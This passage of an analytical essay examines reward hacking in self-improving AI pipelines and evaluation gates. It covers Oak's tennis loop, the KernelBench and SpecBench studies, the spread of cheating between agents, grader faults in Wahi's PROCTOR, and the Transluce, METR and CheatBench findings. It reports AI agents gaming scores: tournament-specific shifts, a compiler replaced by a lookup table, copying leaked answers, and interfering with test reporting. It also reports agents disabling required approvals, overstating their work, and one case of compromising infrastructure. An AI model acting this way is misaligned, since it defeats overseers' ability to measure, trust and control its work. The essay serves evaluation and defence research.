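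Oak reverted the late changes and moved the scoring function from a file the agents could edit to one they couldn't. The score fell to 0.7449, slightly below its starting point. It then reached 0.7611 after about 200 more rounds in several cleaner loops.

The five lines of code that block edits to the scoring file do not solve "the whole class of problem", although he says they do. The code he prints puts the shifts in the function that makes the predictions, which is part of the model and which agents would normally have to edit. His gate now also rejects predictions above 0.99, but an even match shifted by 3.75 comes out at 0.977 and would pass that check. A separate held-out set, which he also recommends, would expose both the shifts and the tournament specialists.

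Oak sometimes describes the late rounds as scheming, but elsewhere writes that the agent never decided to cheat him and simply followed its objective. His evidence establishes overfitting, but he reports no record of why the agents added the shifts, so it doesn't establish deliberate exploitation.

### What 942 matches can show

Oak calls the first eleven rounds honest, but a change can be honest without being an improvement. The usual formula for the sampling error of a ROC-AUC gives a standard error of about 0.020 for the 607 men's matches and 0.027 for the 335 women's matches. The combined score is the average of the two, so its standard error is

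½ · √(0.020² + 0.027²) ≈ 0.017

The entire gain of the first eleven rounds, 0.0155, is smaller than that. The average accepted step, 0.0014, is about a twelfth of it.

This is the standard error of a single score. Two versions tested on the same matches share much of their random error, so the difference between their scores is more reliable. The standard error of that difference is 0.017 · √(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the errors in the two scores. Oak doesn't report ρ. If it were 0.9, the early gain would be about two standard errors, which would be fair evidence for a single change chosen before testing.

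But the gate used these same matches to select every step, and selection alone can produce a rise this large. Suppose each edit has no true effect and moves the measured score by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The edits that happen to raise the score raise it by about 0.8σ on average, so eleven of them add up to 0.0155 if σ is only 0.0018. Eleven successes in a row would have a 1-in-2,048 chance if every agent made a single attempt. However, Oak noticed that agents tested their own ideas and discarded the failures before submitting, so one round could include several attempts.

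The later scores don't resolve the question. Oak doesn't make clear how many of the early changes were still in the version that scored 0.7449. The 0.7611 score is the best from about 200 more rounds, and he revised the split between training and test matches for the later loops, so the two scores may not be comparable. He also credits the specialists with much of the early gain, but a chart caption lists none in the first fifteen rounds.

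The late inflation is much clearer. The rise from 0.7609 to 0.8523 is more than five standard errors, the changes behind it refer to particular tournaments by name, and the score collapsed when Oak removed those changes. Oak had four decades of men's matches available, and a test set eleven times larger, or roughly two seasons of matches, would have cut the standard error to 0.005.

### Longer searches on a visible score

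One run can't show how common this pattern is. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), covers thousands of runs. For this study, Zhao, Srikanth, Wu and Jiang of Weco AI, a company that builds research agents, gave the code agents a public score to optimise and kept a second score private. An appendix to their later study, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), describes the full design.

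They used 43 tasks from KernelBench and ten from ALE-Bench. The KernelBench tasks involve speeding up a kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. The public score was the kernel's speed when timed alone, and the private score was the training speed of a complete model that used it. The ALE-Bench tasks are optimisation problems in areas such as scheduling and packing. Their public score covered a limited set of test cases, and their private score covered the full set. Three language models worked on every task for 100 steps, each a round of proposing and scoring code, and the team repeated each run three times.

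Zhao and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score without improving the private one. By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were reward hacking.

The definition of a hack covers much more than deliberate cheating. In ALE-Bench, as the paper notes, it amounts to overfitting the public cases. In KernelBench it covers real exploits, such as kernels that switch off the calculations a model needs for learning, but it can also cover sound work. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster. Timing noise can easily hide that gain, and if the private result is then 1.0 or slightly less, the kernel counts as a hack.

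According to the abstract, reward hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. But the body of the paper defines these figures as the gap between the share of tasks that succeed on the public score and the share that succeed on the private one. This would explain why 57.8% is below 73.8%, even though all the runs lasted 100 steps.

The gap more than doubled on either reading, but private results did not necessarily get worse. A task with no public gain at step 10 can't count as a hack. If the agent finds a public gain by step 100 and private performance is unchanged, the task adds to the gap. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, and that later steps increasingly select changes that help only the public score. The tennis loop fits this explanation, since the specialists multiplied after ordinary modelling had stopped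 producing records.

### Retrospection

The team tested a lightweight remedy called retrospection. From time to time, the pipeline gives the language model the history of the search, including code changes and scores, and prompts it to assess whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If the model flags exploitation, the pipeline adds that warning to later prompts. The score and the gate stay the same.

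| When the review happens | KernelBench runs counted as hacking | ALE-Bench runs counted as hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new public record | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new record cut the rate by 19 points on KernelBench and raised it by 21 on ALE-Bench. The results for random reviews are even harder to interpret, because there is no obvious reason why reviews after 15% of steps should help when reviews after 10% or 20% do not. Part of that improvement may be luck. An operator could not rely on these results to choose a setting for a new task. Even after a correct warning, the incentive to game the score remains, because the gate still accepts whatever raises the public score.

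### Tests of parts and tests of the whole

In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues moved from small optimisation tasks to complete software systems. The 30 tasks range from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). An agent receives a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests check those features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test may require both in one query.

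The study defines the gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Because the agents start from placeholder code that does almost nothing, this difference in levels is approximately the score-quality gap. Nearly every agent reached a visible pass rate close to 100%, but hidden pass rates varied widely. Agents using Claude Code, for instance, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tested.

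Larger systems had larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Searching longer didn't reliably close the gap. With Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps. Under *autoresearch*, which keeps the best version so far, it was flatter but stayed above zero.

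The most extreme case involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One search produced a working 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and looked up the answers. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the working compiler.

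Such exploits were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues do not regard this as deliberate, although their measure counts it as reward hacking. Some gap is likely even without optimisation pressure, because a test that needs several features is harder to pass. If each feature works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs four of them passes 66% of the time.

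Adding combined tests to the visible set cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on one database task, but the gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Better tests can direct an agent to a problem, but this helps only if the agent is able to solve it.

Human supervision didn't eliminate the gap either. The team also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous supervision and developed against a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. The development suite contained only valid programs, so the compiler had never been penalised for accepting invalid ones.

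### How one shortcut leads to another

A shortcut can change the rest of a run even if the agents do not change their behaviour. Once the gate accepts the shortcut, later versions have to beat its inflated score. If an agent had deleted all the shifts after round 33 of the tennis loop and improved the underlying model by 0.01, the gate would have rejected this better version because its score was lower. Later agents also inherit the code. After one agent had written the code to support tournament specialists, the next needed only a few lines to add another specialist.

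Agents may also take earlier work as a guide to what is allowed. Oak suspected this of the agents in his loop, because each could see that its predecessors had taken increasingly dubious steps and that the gate had kept them. He had no comparison run to test the idea.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In most experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected.

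In teams of 4 and 16 agents, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents saw records produced by their own teams, so the difficulty of a problem could have influenced both who saw a cheat and who cheated. All the agents in this comparison used gpt-5.6-luna.

Vaid also ran experiments that controlled the contents of the record. When the models could see one accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44% to 96%. The rate for gpt-4.1 went up from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's increased from 17% to 58%. The effect is large in all three, but the gap isn't always as wide as 94% against 4%, since gpt-5.6-luna started at 44%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

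Acceptance and examples each affected how often agents cheated. With no teammates' work to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated after reading that code that passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. They could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test that no correct solution could pass.

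That result matters for pipelines that log failed attempts so that agents don't repeat them. If the log includes the full code of a rejected shortcut, the next agent may learn the shortcut from it. An operator could record that the attempt failed and why, and leave out the code.

On a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes. Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after a second. But a warning was much less effective if the record showed that the cheat had already been accepted; 82% still copied it in that case.

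Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task had a faulty test that honest work could not pass. The experiments therefore show how shortcuts spread once they exist, but are weaker evidence of how often shortcuts would arise in a pipeline with sound tests.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found the same kind of spread with ordinary programming tasks and a grader that agents could manipulate. They trained small models until they learned to exploit the grader, then showed their code to 14 other models as reference material for different tasks. They counted code as a hack only if it contained a known exploit, passed the manipulable grader and failed a strict one, which excludes ordinary overfitting.

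How much an exploit spread depended on the model and the exploit. One exploit used a configuration file that made failing tests appear to pass. After seeing ten submissions from a model that relied on it, Claude Opus 4.7 produced hacks in 85% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17%, and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. A cruder exploit, which ended the test program early with a success signal, spread much less. Hu and colleagues suggest that this was because the configuration file looked like a normal part of a test setup, while the early exit had no apparent connection to the task.

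They also built chains in which each agent learned from the one before, after the original source had left. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, the hacks often persisted, and in some chains they multiplied.

A simplified calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose that each agent studies k earlier passing submissions, of which a small fraction x are hacks. About kx of the agents then see one hack. Let θ be the chance that such an agent submits a hack that passes, and let u be the share of agents who solve the task honestly. Among the next set of passing submissions, the fraction of hacks is approximately

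(k · θ / u) · x

With k = 5 and θ = 0.05, the share of hacks falls to about 0.3 times its previous value on an easy task (u = 0.8) but grows by a factor of 2.5 on a hard one (u = 0.1). A pipeline that has used up its easy improvements has a low u, so it is most exposed to copied shortcuts when its honest score has plateaued.

### A lineage in which hacking declined

Reward hacking does not always increase with more rounds. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-day run at Weco AI in which a pipeline rewrote a research agent's code. Each new agent could see only public scores while it worked on a fixed set of research tasks. The gate then compared agents by their solutions' scores on private data. It accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

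The team then measured reward hacking on kernels, a kind of task that had played no part in selection. They tested 38 pairs, each made up of a kernel and a model that used it in training. A pair counted as hacking if the kernel became more than 1.02 times as fast when timed alone, but in training either lost more than half of that speedup or crashed.

| Agent | Share of the 38 pairs counted as hacking |
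|---|---|
| Original agent | 55% |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Agent accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by Weco's engineers | 39% |

The fall from 55% to 32% is a drop from 21 pairs to 12. If the pairs were independent, this drop would be about two standard errors, but results for the same kernel or the same model are probably related. The final agent and the engineers' agent differ by only three pairs, which is too few to rank them. The rate could also fall because an agent speeds up fewer kernels, which would give it fewer chances to count as hacking.

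Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that self-improvement must increase hacking. It is compatible with the KernelBench study because the two studies varied different things. The KernelBench study ran a single search for longer against a score the agent could see. In this study, every agent had only 20 steps per kernel, and the gate between versions used a score hidden from the agent under test. Nobody has reported whether the final agent's hacking rate would rise if it worked on the same kernels for 100 steps.

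The hidden evaluation affected which rewrites survived. About a quarter of the rewrites that the gate rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score, so a gate based on that score would have favoured them. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which accepted rewrites reduced the hacking. One possible cause of the reduction is an instruction in the final agent's prompts, which tells the model that private data will decide its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise.

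The final agent also contained a patch that stopped one task's private scorer from crashing on all its test cases whenever one failed. The repair was legitimate, but it could raise the private grade without improving the agent's research. It also shows that an agent's code could affect how its own hidden evaluation ran.

The final agent beat the original on all four outside benchmarks used to check the grade. Between steps 47 and 85, however, the agent improved clearly on only one, and changes on the other three were within the margin of error. The private grade kept rising through those steps, so some of its later gains may be due to selection.

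### The Goodhart Singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) predicts a general limit to such pipelines. He imagines AI systems that improve themselves in an isolated data centre by testing against benchmarks. He thinks they would appear to approach superintelligence while mostly gaining evaluation skills that don't carry over to the outside world.

Reed argues that broad progress requires using AI in the real economy, because AI systems become good at what they can practise. For most jobs, he says, the available text describes the work but doesn't record someone doing it, so it provides little practice. He argues that simulation can't fill the gap, because the systems couldn't check the simulation against reality, and some of the necessary information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until people act.

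The tennis loop, the KernelBench runs and the *SpecBench* compiler all fit his prediction. Each pipeline kept raising a visible score after the gains had stopped carrying over. The Weco lineage does not fit it if "benchmarks" means only those that the pipeline optimises. Its agents also improved on tasks that were not used for selection, including work on a weather-forecasting model, a subject the selection tasks did not cover. The gain in forecasting skill on that task rose from 0.26 for the original agent to 0.79 for the final one.

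That counterexample is limited, because the outside tasks were also benchmarks, and all of them involved writing code to raise a score. Reed makes an exception for coding, where the text is the work. His main claim concerns skills such as running a large company or curing Alzheimer's disease, and none of these experiments tested anything similar.

The Weco result weakens Reed's case for deployment in one respect. The data behind the private grades already existed, so the pipeline did not have to serve customers to benefit from them. Where reliable records of real outcomes exist, an operator can hold some back and use them to choose between versions. Reed's argument is stronger for work that has left no such records.

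## Faults in the scoring code, the reference answers and the gate

Hidden records of real outcomes protect a pipeline only if its code reads and scores them correctly. Most of the gaps between score and quality described so far can occur even when the grader works perfectly. Real graders also have faults, and a fault in the scoring code affects every round.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026) is a field report that describes such faults. For several months, Wahi ran loops that rewrote prompts for language models doing commercial work. The loops used ten test suites, nine on contracts and legal compliance and one on software quality. Wahi calls the resulting system PROCTOR.

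The report's evidence is limited by its small suites, which had between 9 and 100 cases, most of them fewer than 20. All the models came from one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run, although repeating an unchanged suite typically moved the result by at most one case. Outsiders can't reproduce the numbers because Wahi could not release the systems. Wahi found these faults while doing other work, so the report doesn't show how common each one is. It is mainly useful for showing how particular faults led to particular bad decisions.

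### A broken prompt that beat a working one

One loop rewrote the instructions for a language model that graded software. The model rated each of 54 code directories from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness, and the rewrites were meant to bring its ratings closer to reference scores. Senior engineers had scored 15 of the directories, and a model calibrated against their scores had scored the rest. The loop measured the mean absolute error, the average distance between a rating and its reference score.

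In an early prototype, the model that wrote the candidate prompts replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the grading model returned prose with no ratings. The program that read this prose hit errors, and its error-handling code silently entered a 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the gate accepted the broken prompt, which stayed in place until a human audit found the problem.

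A constant score can beat a useful grader on mean error. Suppose four directories have reference scores of 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a grader scores each one a point too high, giving 3, 4, 4 and 5. The grader ranks the directories perfectly, but its mean error is 1. A program that always answers 3 has a mean error of only 0.5, even though it can't distinguish good code from bad.

Wahi's figures also show that the original prompt, with an error of 0.96, was already worse than a constant answer. An operator can check for this before the first round by scoring deliberately useless answers, such as a constant, an empty reply and a random choice. If any of them scores close to the incumbent, the score isn't ready to guide a search. The error-handling code also needs to record a missing rating as missing, so that the gate can block the comparison between the two versions.

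### Correct work that counted as failure

In another case, a new prompt changed the output format from a single record with named fields to a list of findings. The model returned a valid list with correct classifications, but the scoring script could only read a single record and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding program handled the crash, the loop either halted or recorded a pass rate of 0% and discarded a good change.

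A halt is better than a score of 0%, because someone will investigate a halt. A score of 0% looks like the result of a terrible prompt, and the gate appears from the log to be working correctly. PROCTOR now applies each change provisionally and checks that the prompt still produces the agreed format before any scoring.

A third fault came from a formula. In the compliance suites, the model had to quote the part of a contract that broke a rule. The script compared the words of the quotation, A, with those of the reference passage, B:

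overlap = (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in either)

A quotation passed if the overlap was at least 0.5. Human reviewers often quote only the sentence that matters, or replace standard wording with an ellipsis, and the models did the same. Wahi found that these correct answers failed because their overlap was below 0.5.

The formula also penalises leaving out words from the reference passage more than adding irrelevant ones. Suppose the passage contains 40 different words. A precise quotation of the 18 that matter scores 18/40, or 0.45, and fails. A quotation that copies the whole passage and adds 40 irrelevant words scores 40/80, or 0.5, and passes. A loop that selects for passes could therefore favour prompts that produce padded quotations, even though each score follows the formula exactly.

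### Wrong reference answers

Professional contract reviewers labelled the clauses in the compliance suites, marking each as a violation or not and explaining why in a comment. A program then converted their decisions into reference answers by searching each record for a particular piece of text. If that text was absent, the program labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

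One affected agreement lacked tax clauses that were mandatory in its jurisdiction. The model under test correctly flagged the omission, but the grader used the wrong label and marked the warning as a false alarm. The loop then treated the warning as an error, and its next rewrite deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which raised the score but made the product worse.

Like the broken prompt that won, this fault arose because a program replaced a missing value with a plausible one without reporting it. Here the reviewer's comment contradicted the label, so a script or a person could have found the fault by comparing the two before the loop began.

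### How one wrong number becomes a wrong direction

Three wrong labels among a hundred cases can change a one-off evaluation's score by at most three points, but in a loop they can also determine which rules stay in the product.

Suppose that four of a hundred test contracts lack the mandatory tax clauses, and three of those four are wrongly labelled "compliant". A prompt with the tax rule flags all four and matches one label, while a prompt without it flags none and matches three. Deleting the rule therefore raises the score by two points but reduces the number of correct answers by four.

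The gate's decision was in effect a majority vote among the cases the change affects. The other 96 contracts did not influence the result, however accurate their labels are. Like the shifts in the tennis loop, the deletion is hard to undo, because restoring the rule would lower the score by two points.

The pattern of the errors matters more than their number. If the three wrong labels were on unrelated subjects, deleting any one rule could gain at most one case and would usually lose several correctly labelled ones. But a faulty conversion program tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of contract, so a single edit can gain every mislabelled case. Holding out some of the cases doesn't help if the same program labelled them, because the deletion raises the held-out score too.

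Wahi concludes that optimisation "does not average out evaluator error" but exploits it. This is right for errors that reward a particular change, such as the inverted labels, but an error that shifts both versions' scores equally cancels when the gate compares them.

### Answers within reach

A system can also pass a gate without doing the work the gate is supposed to check, most simply by finding the answers. In Wahi's early runs, the models under test could read files, and their workspace still contained results from previous evaluations, including the reference answers. The models found those answers and copied them.

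Wahi then ran the same suites with the old results deleted and file access removed.

| Suite | Cases | Pass rate with answers in reach | Pass rate when isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 100% | 68.1% |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 100% | 35.3% |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 100% | 70.6% |
| Template completeness | 18 | 100% | 83.3% |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 100% | 78.9% |
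| Policy placement | 9 | 100% | 88.9% |

At least one of these runs was deliberate in the sense used earlier. The model's recorded reasoning contains both a description of the text as the expected answer and a plan to output that exact string. An accidental canary case in the contract suite, which no honest analysis could pass, exposed the fault.

The differences in the table may overstate the effect of copying, because isolation removed the answers and also tools that the models might have used legitimately. Wahi mentions four cases that timed out in a tool-free run because the prompt still included an instruction to open a reference file. A cleaner comparison would leave the tools in place and delete only the old results.

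Leaked answers do more damage in a loop than in a single test. If every version scores 100%, the gate can't distinguish between them. PROCTOR keeps any change that doesn't lower the pass rate, so it would then accept almost anything, including a rewrite that ruined the model's legal analysis, and would reliably reject only changes that stopped the model from copying.

### Scoring code that the optimiser can edit

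If the proposing system can edit the scoring program, it can raise the score without changing the product. The tennis pipeline had this weakness until Oak moved the scoring function into a file that the agents couldn't edit.

Keeping the grader in a separate file only partly protects it if the product runs in the same environment. Researchers at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by interfering with the system that reports test results (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). An operator can avoid this by running the product in one isolated environment and scoring its output in another.

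Metric gaming can do more harm than producing a false score. According to *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reward gaming played a part in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents, under evaluation with reduced safeguards, compromised research infrastructure and then breached the AI company Hugging Face.

### A gate that accepts no work

Nishio's *Zero Changes Passed Our Quality Gate* describes a failure that required neither leaked answers nor access to the scoring code. Nishio's company, GitAuto, sells an AI agent that improves software tests. Its pipeline scores test files on 41 checks and assigns an agent to improve any file that scores poorly.

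One test file ran every line of the code it tested but checked only that the code returned something. The code always did, so the tests would have passed whatever it returned. The pipeline had correctly marked the file as weak, but the agent saw full line coverage, reported that there was nothing to improve, and closed the task without changing anything.

The gate then checked the files the agent had changed for formatting errors, type errors and test failures. The agent had changed no files, so there were no errors and the task passed. A rule that every changed file must pass is always satisfied when nothing has changed. Nishio attributes the result to this gap in the gate, not to cleverness on the agent's part.

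The company now rejects an agent's first attempt to finish a quality task without making changes. It accepts the second, because the original assessment may have been wrong and the pipeline shouldn't loop forever. An agent can therefore still pass by submitting no changes twice, and closing this gap completely would require a person to review the second attempt. When the agent does make changes, the pipeline repeats the quality assessment that prompted the task. This remedy is more general because it checks whether the original problem has gone away.

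### How often agents evade checks in ordinary use

Transluce, a research lab that studies the behaviour of AI systems, looked for similar conduct in 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from its own staff and others from *SWE-chat*, a dataset of sessions by open-source developers. A language model checked each session against written criteria, and a second model challenged every case the first had marked as severe.

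The study found severe evasion of checks in 1.9% of sessions, where agents weakened a test or review without permission, for example by switching off a required approval and merging their own code. Agents seriously overstated what they had done or verified in 1.8% of sessions, which may overlap with the first group. In their recorded reasoning, agents often called the evasion pragmatic or expedient, so many of these cases look more like impatience with a procedure than an attempt to raise a score.

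The 1.9% figure depends heavily on whose sessions were in the sample. Almost half of the severe evasions came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user's review rules were unusually explicit. Without those sessions, the rate would be about 1%, assuming they were only a small share of the total. The rate was higher than 1.9% among sessions with a test or review to evade, because many sessions had neither. The sample also includes little private company work. The study can't be used to rank models, because different models handled different tasks for different people.

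A second source, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model classified 217 (6.0%) as reward hacking, 87 (2.4%) as faked metrics and 45 (1.2%) as tampering with tests. A report can belong to several categories, so these counts can't be added together.

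These percentages are shares of complaints and don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many sessions went by without a report. The collectors also haven't verified the incidents. Reward hacking is probably under-represented, since a user who sees passing tests has no reason to complain. Users notice a deleted database immediately, and destructive actions account for 622 of the reports.

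Audits of benchmark runs can find problems without users noticing them first. *Every Model Cheats* describes an audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues of 464 successful runs on Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. In 16 of them (3.4%), the agent had found a published solution or overwritten the tests.

### Three results from one evaluation

An evaluator that detects cheating still has to decide how to score it. This decision can matter more than anything else in the measurement, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person.

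METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In some runs it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

| How METR scored detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
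| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures describe the same model's behaviour on the same tasks, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

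Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the evaluator drops the five tasks. At this task length, the model is above the 50% line only if cheating counts as success.

Each rule rests on a different assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Scoring the runs as failures assumes it would have failed all five, which probably understates its ability, while scoring them as successes assumes it would have solved them all. Leaving them out assumes the remaining tasks are representative, but METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks once it removed the cheating runs.

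The choice is simpler for a self-improving pipeline, because its gate influences future versions as well as measuring the current one. Counting detected cheating as success rewards it directly. Excluding those attempts also creates an incentive to cheat, because a version can raise its pass rate, from 20% to 40% in the example, by cheating on tasks it would otherwise fail. Counting detected cheating as failure is therefore the safest rule for a gate, even if it sometimes rejects a capable version.

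### Do the newest models cheat less?

In December 2026, several news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models rarely cheat. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, described them in the headline as "far less likely to cheat". If this were generally true, operators could worry less about their gates.

The claim comes from the reward-hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety evaluations. Gray Swan tested 20 models on ordinary tasks and reported the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

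iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. CheatBench, which Phan and colleagues published three months earlier, is less reassuring. It gives agents difficult tasks in ten categories, each with an opportunity to cheat, such as a clue to the location of a competitor's work.

| Model | Gray Swan, December 2026 | CheatBench, September 2026 |
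|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Not tested (GPT-6 Astra: 47%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | Not tested (Claude Fable 5.1: 46%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

Both tests support the claim that some models cheat much less than others. Claude Opus 5.5 has a low cheating rate in both, while Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have high rates. The exact order at the top of Gray Swan's ranking is less certain. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios would score 4%, so a single scenario could explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%.

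The claim that cheating has declined over time is much weaker. Gray Swan's result compares current models with rivals, not predecessors. The fall from 47% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra could reflect better training, an easier test, or both. In CheatBench, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, cheated less on matched tasks than newer models from the same companies. The older models found fewer of the planted clues, but also acted on fewer of those they found.

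A low average can also hide high cheating rates on particular kinds of work. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 62% of CheatBench's mathematical research runs and in none of its software tasks. The software around the model also affects the rate. When Phan and colleagues replaced the developer's own agent program with a general one, the average cheating rate for Muse Spark 1.3, a Meta model, rose from 42% to 97%.

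Gray Swan keeps its test cases private, which stops developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking what counted as cheating. According to its *Research-First AI Security*, the company offers testing and security services to frontier AI labs, so it has commercial ties to the businesses it ranks. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. The company also developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, but the tracker still placed Nvidia's open models among the worst for reward hacking.

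A drop in visible cheating might also mean that models are hiding it better. METR wrote in June that if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, it could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. CheatBench provides a little evidence against one version of this worry, since agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less than the others. This finding does not cover suspicions that agents kept out of their recorded reasoning.

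Operators can use these rankings to choose a model, but the rankings don't justify leaving the answers or the scoring code where the model can access them. Phan and colleagues warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they planted.

### Separating the roles

Instructions alone don't reliably prevent cheating. Phan and colleagues found that adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar reminder to the prompt could substantially reduce cheating but didn't eliminate it, and one model cheated more when reminded to do its own work. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it should not look at a colleague's submission, then opened the file in its next action.

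Wahi's remedy is to limit what each part of the pipeline is able to do. PROCTOR has four components:

| Component | Job | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Explains why training cases failed | May not suggest new prompt text |
| Optimiser | Drafts a small change to the prompt | Can't run tests, see the scoring program or apply its own draft |
| Reviewer (Wahi's "Teacher") | Reads the draft and approves or rejects it | Can't write or apply changes |
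| Orchestrator | Runs the tests, keeps the records and applies approved changes | May apply only what has passed the mechanical checks and the reviewer |

The critic, optimiser and reviewer are language models with no memory of earlier iterations. They also have no access to files, so they can't read a leaked answer or edit the grader, whatever their instructions say. A bad change also has to get past several components before it reaches the product.

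Each draft goes through three gates:

1. Mechanical checks. A program counts the edits and examples, looks for text that tells the product to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format is unchanged.
2. Review. The language model judges whether the draft expresses a general rule or merely memorises a test case, along with other qualities that a simple program can't assess.
3. Re-evaluation. The orchestrator applies the draft, runs the training cases again and restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

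A mechanical rejection is final even if the reviewer would approve the draft, so a persuasive explanation can't rescue a draft that breaks a fixed rule. The order also saves money, because a draft that fails the first gate is rejected before the tests run and costs almost nothing. In one run on a hundred cases, the critic, optimiser and reviewer used about 15,000 tokens (the units of text that language models process), while running the tests used about 45 million.

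The separation isn't complete. Wahi's principle is that no component both judges and acts, but the orchestrator measures whether a change worked and also applies it. Wahi describes the orchestrator as an agent with access to files, so it can reach the scoring code even though the optimiser can't. A stricter design would run scoring in a separate service that the orchestrator can call but can't modify.

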